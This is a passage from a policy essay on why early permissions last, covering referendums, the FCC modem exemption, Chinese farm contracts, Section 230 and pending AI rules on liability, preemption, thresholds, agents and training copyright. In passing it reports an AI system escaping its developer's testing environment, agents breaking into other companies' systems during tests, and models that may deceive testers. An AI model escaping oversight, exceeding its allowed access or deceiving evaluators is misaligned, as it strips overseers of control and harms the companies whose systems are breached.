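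Refusals seem less durable in local votes about money. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, compared municipalities that narrowly approved spending on land conservation with those that narrowly rejected it. Those that rejected it later held about 0.5 more referendums on the subject and passed about 0.28 more. A town can fairly easily put the same request on the next ballot, whereas reviving a defeated state law takes a statewide campaign.

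### Fading attention

Freitas-Groff explains the persistence of policies mostly by attention. A measure tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and nobody reopens the question even if voters would now decide it differently. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people change their minds because a policy exists, or that policies build their own support over time. This counts against the idea that rules last because firms and citizens adapt to them. Adaptation may still matter a great deal for particular laws, but the referendum policies mostly lasted without it.

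The effect was similar across policy topics, across the political spectrum, and in states with easier or harder routes to the ballot. Neither Freitas-Groff's five-point rating of a policy's importance nor official forecasts of its cost predicted how long the choice would last. Choices were less likely to last when a policy directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the election season. Negotiable policies were also an exception, as tax proposals and bills in Congress that failed often passed later in a weaker form.

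A later version of the paper also simulates votes that are less close. For policies with more than 55% support, the effect of passing is about a quarter smaller after a century, because such policies are more likely to pass eventually even if they fail at first. That would reduce a 40-point effect to about 30 points.

The evidence has several limits as a guide to early permissions. The sample has too few policies on any single subject to show whether, for example, technology rules behave differently. It records whether a version of the policy is in force, so a state that reached the same goal through a very different law would count as not having it. A policy can also stay in force long after it has stopped mattering. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in Congress and in other countries' referendums, but those samples are smaller and end earlier. Hardly any policy in the sample was as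 well known as Section 230, and Freitas-Groff's evidence suggests that this fame should make Section 230 easier to undo.

### The telephone exemption

A count of policies in force would miss some of the ways permissions end. A legislature or agency can repeal a rule outright. Judges or regulators can narrow it, so that the same words cover less. Or it can be replaced, either by a new rule that does the same job on different terms or by a change that leaves the old rule with no practical effect. The exemption of data services from telephone access charges survived an attempted repeal but was later narrowed and replaced.

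In 1983 the FCC temporarily exempted data firms from the access charges that long-distance carriers paid to local telephone companies, because sudden charges might have ruined small firms. In 1987 it proposed to end the exemption. Home computers with modems were still uncommon, but their owners were unusually easy to organise because they could spread the news over the services the charge would affect. They called the charge a "modem tax" and sent the FCC thousands of letters, and the commission dropped the plan the following year.

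The telephone companies tried again in the mid-1990s, complaining that internet users tied up their exchanges for hours. This time the FCC received hundreds of thousands of emails, and in 1997 it decided to keep the exemption, with no end date. A measure meant to last a few years had become permanent. The decisive fight had come only four years after the exemption began, when very few people benefited from it. The exemption survived while people were paying close attention to it, so fading attention can't explain why it lasted.

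The FCC later narrowed the exemption without much trouble. AT&T had begun to carry ordinary long-distance calls partly over internet equipment and argued that it therefore owed no access charges on them. In 2004 the FCC ruled that these were still telephone calls and that the charges applied. The ruling affected few households, so nobody organised a second letter campaign. In 2011 the commission began phasing out most access charges. By then most Americans online had broadband, so the exemption for dial-up calls was worth almost nothing even before the charges ended.

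### Contracts for thirty more years

Chinese leaders twice withdrew permission for household farming, in Yongjia in 1957 and in Anhui in 1962. Both times the practice was recent, covered a limited area and had lost whatever support it had among top leaders.

After 1982 the state instead kept lengthening the permission. Early contracts often ran for only one to three years, which gave families little reason to improve the soil. Under Document No. 1 of 1984, villages were to offer terms of at least 15 years. In 1993 the leadership promised another 30 years once those terms ran out, and a 2002 law gave the 30-year term for farmland a firmer legal basis. Xi Jinping announced a further 30 years in 2017, a decade before most of the current contracts expire. Many will therefore run until the late 2050s.

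The party had a chance to take the land back at every expiry. This would have been legally simple, because the collective still owned the land, but politically harder. Hundreds of millions of migrant workers had come to treat the family plot as insurance against losing their city jobs. By the 1990s, a return to collective farming would have meant taking plots from most of the country's families at once, whereas in 1962 it had meant taking them mainly from families in one province.

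Officials found it easier to withdraw the permission a little at a time. Many villages redrew the plots every few years as families grew and shrank. In the 1990s some villages took back part of the land and leased it to the highest bidders, until the central leadership told them to stop in 1997. Local governments have also requisitioned much farmland for roads, factories and housing.

The state has not ended household contracts, but the small farms they created are slowly disappearing. The state lets a family keep its contract while renting out the right to farm the land. By 2016 families had transferred about a third of contracted land in this way, often to larger farms.

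### Section 230 since 2018

Congress left Section 230, which shields websites from liability for users' posts, intact for more than twenty years. The first real cut was FOSTA, a 2018 sex-trafficking law that passed the Senate 97 to 2. It lets victims bring federal civil claims against websites, and states prosecute them, despite Section 230. Craigslist closed its American personal ads within days of the Senate vote. But the government seized Backpage, the law's main target, just before FOSTA was signed, using powers it already had. By 2021 federal prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offence only once, according to the Government Accountability Office. The law seems to have changed the behaviour of cautious sites more than that of criminal ones.

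The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Goldman reads it as overriding Section 230 for this material. The Act came 28 years after Kenneth Zeran asked for a similar rule in 1997, and it covers only one kind of post.

Judges have narrowed Section 230 more than legislators have. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's software had recommended to the girl. A federal appeals court covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware ruled that such recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230, which covers other people's speech, did not protect them. Goldman says this "functionally repealed" Section 230 in that region, since nearly every site chooses what to show.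 That is the widest reading of the decision, and a forum that lists posts in order of arrival has a much better case than TikTok did.

Other plaintiffs blame a product's design. They argue that endless scrolling, notifications and weak age checks would harm teenagers whatever the posts were about. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts accepted this distinction in a case against Instagram, as Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports. The companies reply that these features would not addict anyone without the posts. After a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction, Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict because she had been hooked on other people's content, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge refused to void the $6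 million award, Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Endless scrolling is plainly a design choice, but it does little harm without posts people want to see, so the line between design and content will probably stay unclear until the Supreme Court rules on it.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made Section 230 less useful to companies without deciding what it covers. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta wanted to appeal immediately against a ruling that let thousands of addiction claims proceed. Companies can appeal that early only if the law protects them from being sued at all, not just from losing. Meta relied on a line in Section 230 saying that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. The judges thought this merely overrode state law. They noted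 that the original House version lacked the line, and that the lawmakers who added it had described their changes as "minor modifications". They concluded that Section 230 is a defence, so Meta must wait for a final judgment before it appeals.

The difference matters because much of Section 230's value lay in ending cases early. If a trial judge now wrongly lets a claim through, the company pays for the whole case before anyone corrects the mistake. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the judges ignored a 2008 decision by a larger panel of the same court, which said the law protects sites from "costly and protracted legal battles". The law still gives companies some protection, though. The trial judge had already found that it barred some of the claims and called it "a fairly significant limitation" on others. The appeals court did not decide whether those rulings were right, as EPIC's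 *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) points out.

Sixteen days later Meta settled with the states for $17 billion. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, 47 states had sued, and a loss could have cost the company up to $1.4 trillion. Meta also agreed to sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Lawsuits thus forced changes on the largest social media company without any change to the 26 words of Section 230, enacted in 1996. More than 3,000 other federal suits against the industry can go ahead, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026).

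### Would a repeal vote pass?

Carson called the consequences of Section 230 "nearly uncorrectable". Goldman, who defends the law, wrote in February 2026 that no politically powerful group still publicly supports it, and that repeal would pass either chamber "by overwhelming margins" if it came to a vote.

There is some evidence for this. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. It has five sponsors from each party, which is rare for a contentious bill. The Epoch Times' *Lawmakers, Parents Push to Make Suing Tech Firms Easier* reports that a House bill from Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, set the repeal for the end of December 2026. The FOSTA vote also shows that very few senators will defend Section 230's protections when the subject is child abuse.

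But the vote hasn't happened. The Senate bill was still awaiting consideration in June 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, and Richard Durbin, who co-wrote it, retires then. Even the bill's sponsors seem to have other priorities. When Medill News Service asked Senator Richard Blumenthal about its chances in committee, he said he wanted a vote on the Kids Online Safety Act, which had "even stronger bipartisan support". Sponsoring a repeal carries little risk if nobody expects it to reach the floor, so the number of sponsors probably overstates how many would vote for it knowing that it would take effect.

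Narrower bills have got further. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators have attached one to the annual defence bill. It would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. The House passed a children's safety package in June by 267 votes to 117, but it left out the duty of care that senators consider essential, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. The two chambers agree that something should change but keep disagreeing about what. There are also replacement proposals. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, for example, would keep the shield only for companies that meet new privacy and transparency duties, according to Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship,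 Children's Safety*.

Goldman may well be right about how a vote would go, but Congress still might not hold one. Freitas-Groff reached a similar conclusion about referendums, where the people who decide what to propose are "very much in the driver's seat". But referendum policies survive because nobody is thinking about them, whereas Section 230 survives partly because so many people want incompatible changes to it.

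"Nearly uncorrectable" is therefore too strong for the law itself, which has lost several important parts since 2018, but it fits the consequences better. Repeal in 1998 would have affected a small industry of message boards, while repeal now would affect companies with billions of users and very good lawyers, which would probably adapt better than a volunteer forum could. Repeal also wouldn't guarantee that injured people could sue in court. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, argues that its users have agreed to take claims to private arbitration. Hawley and Durbin introduced a separate bill in November to stop that.

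## Which early AI rules are choices of this kind

Most of the AI rules that legislators debate would impose duties, but five permissive choices were still unsettled in December 2026. Three of them depend on American laws from 1976, 1996 and 1999, which were written with photocopiers, message boards and automatic stock orders in mind. Judges may therefore make some of the most important early choices about AI, as they did for the internet when they interpreted Section 230.

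### Whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes

Section 230 protects a service from suits over information supplied by "another information content provider." An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. If a chatbot makes up a fraud conviction for a real plumber, the company behind the chatbot seems to be the provider, because nobody else wrote the sentence. The user typed the question and other people wrote the training text, but the words "in part" allow more than one person to be responsible.

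Other answers are closer to what a review site does. Suppose someone asks an assistant about the plumber. If it repeats three customers' reviews word for word, Section 230 probably protects the company. If its summary changes "arrived late and looked tired" to "arrived drunk", the company probably loses that protection, because no customer wrote the damaging part. The Ninth Circuit took roughly this approach in a 2008 case against the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, asking whether the site had materially contributed to what made a listing unlawful.

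Companies could cite a 2019 ruling in which a federal appeals court in Washington protected Google for turning locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map, and argue that a model also just changes the form of other people's information. That argument is plausible when the model closely summarizes a source and much weaker when it writes an essay. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond choosing or presenting content and so might not be protected by Section 230. Cox and Wyden told The Washington Post the same year that their law does not protect generative AI. Judges don't have to follow them, and their views in 2023 are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1996.

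The best-known early lawsuits ended without settling whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies. A Georgia radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely accused him of embezzlement, and OpenAI won in 2025 under ordinary defamation law. A Florida mother sued the companion app Character.AI over her son's suicide. The company argued free speech rather than Section 230, a judge let most of the case proceed, and the parties settled in January 2026. Companies may prefer not to test the law, since an early defeat would set a precedent against all of them. *Anderson v. TikTok* makes a defeat more likely, because if choosing a stranger's video counts as TikTok's own speech, a new paragraph written by a chatbot surely counts as its company's speech.

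A victory would create a very broad permission covering every conversational product, including those for tutoring or medical advice, and new companies could rely on it without seeking approval. The first appeals court ruling could matter as much as the Fourth Circuit's in 1997.

Congress could overrule the courts or settle the question first. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, S. 1993, to remove Section 230's protection from claims involving a service's "use or provision" of generative AI. That wording might reach a volunteer forum that uses a language model to catch spam, if someone sued over a post the model had missed. Ted Cruz blocked Hawley's attempt to pass the bill without a recorded vote, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress. Hawley and Durbin later proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and make developers answer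 for defective designs. That bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. For now, a company that relies on Section 230 to protect its chatbot risks losing in court.

### Overriding state laws

Federal preemption would let AI developers ignore state rules on any subject the federal law takes over, including rules that nobody has proposed yet. A president can't grant this alone, so President Trump's executive order of December 2025 went after state AI laws indirectly, by setting up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatening to withhold some of their broadband money. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a moratorium on state AI rules that was originally planned to last ten years.

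In a legislative framework sent in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. The second request comes closest to Section 230, because it would protect the maker of a tool from liability for what other people do with it. If Congress wrote this protection broadly, a state could not fine a company whose model had helped a fraudster, even if the company had ignored complaints about him.

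The bills in Congress mostly pair preemption with new federal duties. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has a draft bill that would require large developers to manage catastrophic risk and report to the Department of Homeland Security. According to a summary from her office, it would also override state rules on how frontier developers manage that risk.

The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It grew out of a June draft that would have "federalized" the leading state laws on catastrophic AI risk, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The draft's preemption would have lasted three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but the consumer group Public Knowledge still opposed it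 because it would have prevented states from making even mild transparency rules. The sponsors then narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues that the bill itself regulates, and the group came to favor the bill (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*).

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. States could add no new duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for such risks, but they would keep their general laws, and an injured person could still sue under those.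 That right to sue removes much of Carson's worry about a hidden immunity.

At first, then, developers would gain little beyond dealing with one set of rules instead of three, but they would gain more as the technology changed. If Illinois decided in 2029 that auditors should check whether models deceive their testers, the state could not require it. A federal under secretary might be able to add a similar requirement by rule, but otherwise Congress would have to act. The July summary gives no end date for the preemption, whereas a final order against a dangerous model would expire after 90 days unless the department made a new finding.

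*Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the website GreaterWrong, also warns that the federal rules might not survive review, and calls displacing named state laws with them "a bold bet." If the federal duties fell and the preemption stayed, developers would face neither those duties nor the state laws. Congress could avoid that with a clause making the preemption depend on the duties.

Anthropic's position has moved. In June it urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. In October Politico published a bill that the company had been circulating, and safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The proposals differ most in how the government could stop a model:

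| Proposal | State rules displaced | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Commerce issues a temporary order, which the developer can contest |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws (no published text) | Government blocks a release, and the developer can go to court |
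| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Much the same as FRONTIER, plus state suspensions of a model over catastrophic risk | Commerce must persuade a federal court first |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic's draft would require a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of letting the model run.

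Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, complains mainly that evaluators would need no licence and that a dangerous model would be much harder to block. Hashim also finds the bill rigid, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim's comparison with existing law seems the strongest point. The draft would stop state courts from suspending a model on these grounds, removing a power that exists today, even if nobody has used it. Anthropic has since called its preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

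None of these proposals had become law by early December. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, on a duty of care for developers. By late September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan issued a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text still to come. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though a federal standard could follow.

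### Developers and models below the line

Every threshold in a safety law is a permissive choice, because it exempts whoever falls below it from some or all of the law's duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and applies its heaviest duties only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect that month, and requires independent audits, starting in 2028, only for large frontier developers.

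Revenue is a convenient measure but a poor guide to danger. A laboratory could raise $4 billion, spend $3 billion of it on training and sell nothing. Under SB 53 it would have to publish a report when it released a model, but not a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test of $1 billion over three years, which this laboratory would meet. But a "large" developer must also have more than $50 million in gross revenue, so the laboratory would still be exempt from the framework and audit requirements.

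Revenue thresholds cover more companies as the industry grows, while thresholds based on computing power cover fewer of the models that can do a given thing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 8 × 10²⁶ calculations today could be matched in two years with 10²⁶, which is right at the threshold, so the exemption would grow without anyone voting to expand it.

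The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary change the thresholds by rule, but the sponsors' summary mentions only the power to increase them. An official could therefore exempt more developers, while covering more of them would presumably take an act of Congress. This would make the permission easier to widen than to withdraw. The limit has some logic, since it would stop an ambitious regulator from extending the rules to small firms. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praised the bill for covering "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

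The EU's AI Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, along with research and testing on any AI before it reaches the market. Legislators wanted to spare universities. AI companies now use unreleased models for their own research, and they can argue that this work is exempt too. However, the Act also applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and a model that writes a company's code every day looks like one. This ambiguity matters more the longer a company uses its best model without releasing it. The FRONTIER Act avoids the ambiguity by explicitly covering internal use in its safety frameworks and emergency orders.

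The EU has also granted a temporary permission by delaying its duties for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

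The 16-month delay could have effects that last for years, because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. An employer that buys a hiring tool in November 2027 could still be using the same version in 2032, even if it never met the requirements. The EU could also postpone the duties again, and the FCC's temporary telephone exemption became permanent. The companies that would lobby for another delay already exist, but so do consumer groups and trade unions that want the duties to start.

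### Software that signs contracts

In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the American states, published the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Forty-nine states adopted it, and New York has its own law. Under the Act, two programs can form a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters were thinking of a shop's computer reordering stock from a supplier's computer. In their official comments, they also raised the possibility that artificial intelligence would one day let programs act autonomously, and invited courts to interpret the Act accordingly. They showed more foresight than Congress did in 1996, though they did not try to predict who would use such programs or for what.

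OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects, and OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month in December 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). No legislature had to approve this. Allowing these agents shows several of the warning signs: starting is cheap, users keep what they save, and anyone can copy a neighbour. It probably has increasing returns as well, since agents become more useful as more shops accept them, and shops have more reason to accept them as more people use them.

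The old Act deals poorly with mistakes made by a person's own agent. Suppose a woman tells her agent to book a flight for under $300 and it buys a non-refundable ticket for $900. The Act lets people cancel an error they made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct it and they act quickly. Here her own program made the error, so she probably owes the airline $900. Any claim she has is against the agent's maker, whose terms of service may well limit it. If ten million people each let an agent make one booking a month, and one in 10,000 went wrong like this, there would be 1,000 such disputes a month. Card companies may decide most of them through their refund policies.

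Businesses have less room to escape liability for what their own programs do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

It is hard to say who is responsible when an AI agent breaks into a computer system. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Techdirt notes that working out which person is difficult. It could be the user who set the task or the company that runs the agent. The answer will affect how the permission grows. If the company is responsible, it has a strong reason to restrain its agents, and if the user is, many people will hesitate to give an agent an open-ended task.

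Private firms could limit the permission sooner than legislators do. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon from customers' accounts. The 1999 Act did not remove gatekeepers such as large shops that can keep agents out. Withdrawing the permission itself would be slow, because legislators would have to amend dozens of state laws or pass a federal one, and much ordinary automated trade relies on the same wording.

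### Copying books, pictures and songs for training

AI companies copied enormous numbers of copyrighted works before any court had ruled on whether this was legal. In American law, that depends on fair use, a doctrine that lets people copy without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh four factors, and usually the most important are whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

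In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, within two days of each other, on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. One of them, William Alsup, decided that Anthropic's training was fair use because it was highly transformative, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. For that many books, the statutory minimum of $750 each would have totaled $375 million, and the maximum for deliberate infringement, $150,000 each, would have totaled $75 billion. Because the payment was for piracy, it gives other companies a reason to buy their books but not to stop training on them.

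Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the second case, but only because the authors had offered little evidence. He thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. Alsup had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write creates competition for authors. But a model can produce far more writing than a school's pupils can, so Chhabria's argument seems better for types of writing that a model can produce cheaply and readers will accept.

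Another judge, Stephanos Bibas, had ruled earlier that year against Ross Intelligence, which used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. Ross appealed. The Supreme Court has not ruled on training, so permission to train in the United States rests on a few trial judges' opinions. The practice began as a breach that owners could not or did not stop, much as villagers divided their land before the party approved.

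Elsewhere, legislators acted first. Japan changed its law in 2018 to allow copying for data analysis unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner, and Singapore passed a similar exception in 2021. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine texts and data they can lawfully access, but owners can opt out unless a research institution is doing the mining for science. These laws came before ChatGPT, and legislators were mostly picturing researchers who search articles for patterns rather than products that generate text.

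Developers can choose where to train, so a generous rule in one country has effects in others. In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image generator, because the training had happened abroad. The High Court then held in November 2025 that the finished model was not an infringing copy. The same month, a Munich court took a different view in a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised, and decided that Germany's data-mining exception did not cover the memorised lyrics. The EU tries to prevent developers from avoiding its rules by training elsewhere. It requires those who sell general-purpose models there to respect European opt-outs, wherever they train.

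An owner who opts out today affects only later copying. Models already trained on the work stay in use, and nobody has a reliable and cheap way to remove one book from a trained model. A Supreme Court ruling against AI companies could make them pay for past copying, and perhaps license works in future, but it probably wouldn't return the market to where it was in 2020.

### How AI differs from the older cases

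The activity that AI rules permit changes unusually quickly. AI is not obviously spreading faster than household farming, which took over nearly all of rural China in about four years. But a contracted plot in 1984 was much the same as one in 1980, so people could judge one by the other. Software that answered questions in 2023 now makes purchases, and during tests in the summer of 2026 it broke into other companies' systems. If a legislator allows "AI agents", their abilities will have changed before the first lawsuit ends. Within three months of the FRONTIER Act's introduction, Hashim argued that events had overtaken it.

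Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so inspecting them is far easier than inspecting every message board would have been in 1996. Parson's record of past technologies suggests that this kind of concentration helps regulators. But a small group of rich firms can also organise easily, as Callander's argument predicts, and one of them has already written a federal bill. Downloadable models reduce the inspectors' advantage without reducing the lobbying, because thousands of people can run and alter a model that one company released.

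Officials in 2026 also have more warning about AI than Congress had about the effects of Section 230. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it, Representative Erin Houchin said that a leading AI system had just escaped its developer's testing environment, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire". But the warnings are mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Congress gives much less attention to hiring tools that nobody has to check or flights that nobody meant to buy.

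Some possible harms from AI can't be undone, and the same was true of the deaths that trans fats caused. But those deaths came gradually, which left decades to act, while the FRONTIER Act is aimed at single incidents that kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Its emergency orders would work if someone saw the danger in time and the model ran on its developer's own servers. They would do little if thieves or enthusiasts had already copied the model's files, because the copies would keep running even if Commerce ordered the developer to stop using the model.

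## Choosing among early AI rules

A government should want good evidence before it allows the release of model files that nobody can recall, or grants an immunity that nobody can repeal once a rich industry depends on it. How long it should wait for that evidence depends on what would be lost by waiting. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value", and it can determine whether a permission is a good idea.

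### What a way back is worth

As an invented example, suppose a permission has a 60% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 40% chance of causing a loss of 200. If the legislature can never revoke it, granting it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so refusing is better than granting it now. The legislature could also wait until it knows the outcome and grant the permission only if it would be beneficial. If the delay cuts the benefit to 70, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 70 = 42.

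The legislature could instead grant the permission now and withdraw it if things go badly. If withdrawal always works and holds the loss to 20, this option is worth 60 − 8 = 52, the best of the three. If withdrawal works only half the time, the average loss in the bad case is 110 and the value falls to 60 − 44 = 16. Granting the permission now beats waiting only if withdrawal succeeds at least 86% of the time.

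Someone could dispute every number here, and some of them matter much more than others:

| Changed assumption | Chance of withdrawal needed to beat waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| The chance of a good result is 80% | 44% |
| Delay cuts the benefit to 50 | 69% |
| Waiting gives an answer only half the time, and the legislature refuses if it still doesn't know | 57% |
| The loss reaches 40 before withdrawal | 97% |
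| The worst loss is 2,000 | 99% |

If the chance of a good result is above about 87%, granting a permission forever is better than waiting, so an optimist can justify one that will be fairly hard to withdraw. A pessimist will point to harms that show up slowly, as with trans fats, because more is lost before the permission is withdrawn. People also disagree about whether we learn anything by waiting, since some harms appear only when many people use a product.

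The example leaves out the possibility that a scare leads a legislature to withdraw a permission that was working well. If that happened to one good permission in five and removed half its benefit, the 52 would fall to 46. The example also adds up everyone's gains and losses, although the company that gains seldom bears the losses.

*Metis AI* (2026) traces this reasoning to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues the freedom to act differently later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the idea to companies adopting AI, cites a stricter test, under which a choice counts as an option only if the holder has a credible right to act later and the possible loss is limited. A law that promises to "revisit" an immunity in five years would probably fail this test.

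### Learning from use

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up may reveal a danger but cannot be undone, while waiting delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from a speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can scale up in each period. The regulator raises the cap quickly, slowly or not at all, depending on the evidence that comes in.

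They also prove that, of the policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would still want to enforce later. That matters because firms will ignore a threat of withdrawal if they expect the regulator to back down. The model does not cover what to measure, though. A cap on AI could apply to computing power, users or the tasks a system performs without supervision, and a firm might get around any one of these caps.

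Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, reaches a result more favorable to permissive rules. In this model, two competing technologies might each be harmful, and nobody finds out until businesses use them. Trouble-free use is only partly reassuring. If each technology starts with a 50% chance of being harmful, and half the economy uses each without incident, that chance falls to one in three.

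Gans then compares four policies for when A has proved harmful and B is still uncertain. Banning research on A is the worst, because businesses keep using the harmful version and nobody improves it. Banning the use of A is better. A tax equal to A's harm does at least as well as banning its use, because businesses can still use A if it improves enough to be worth the harm. Making businesses pay for harm after it occurs does at least as well as the tax.

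Suppose an improved A is worth 200 to a business and does 150 of harm, for a net gain of 50. B is worth 100 and has a one-in-three chance of doing the same harm, so its expected net gain is also 50. A tax of 150 on A alone leaves the business with 50 from A and 100 from B, which pushes it towards B, the technology nobody understands yet. Under full liability, the business also expects to pay 50 for B, so the two are worth the same to it.

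But a business can't pay more than it has. If its liability stops at the 100 it earns from B, its expected bill is only 33, and B looks better than it is. In the model, liability still does at least as well as the tax. But the case for bans gets stronger if the harm is greater than the value of even the improved technology. Gans also assumes that businesses can switch technologies freely, and notes that irreversible choices could change the results. The model is therefore a good argument for making AI companies pay for false accusations and botched purchases, but it is much less informative about an accident that would bankrupt the company responsible.

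### Permit by default

The harm from delay is easy to overlook, because nobody can name the people who would have used a product that never existed. Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, gives the example of an economist who was ridiculed at an FCC hearing in 1959 for proposing to auction radio frequencies. The FCC did not start auctions until the 1990s, and Thierer thinks the old licensing system held back wireless services for decades. Computer makers, by contrast, needed no licence, so Steve Jobs and Bill Gates could launch a product without asking anyone.

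Thierer wants governments to treat AI products as "innocent until proven guilty". Under this approach, product recalls, consumer protection law, industry standards and the courts would deal with products that turn out to be harmful. In terms of the worked example, Thierer in effect believes that delay cuts the benefit far below 70 and that the chance of a good result is well above 60%.

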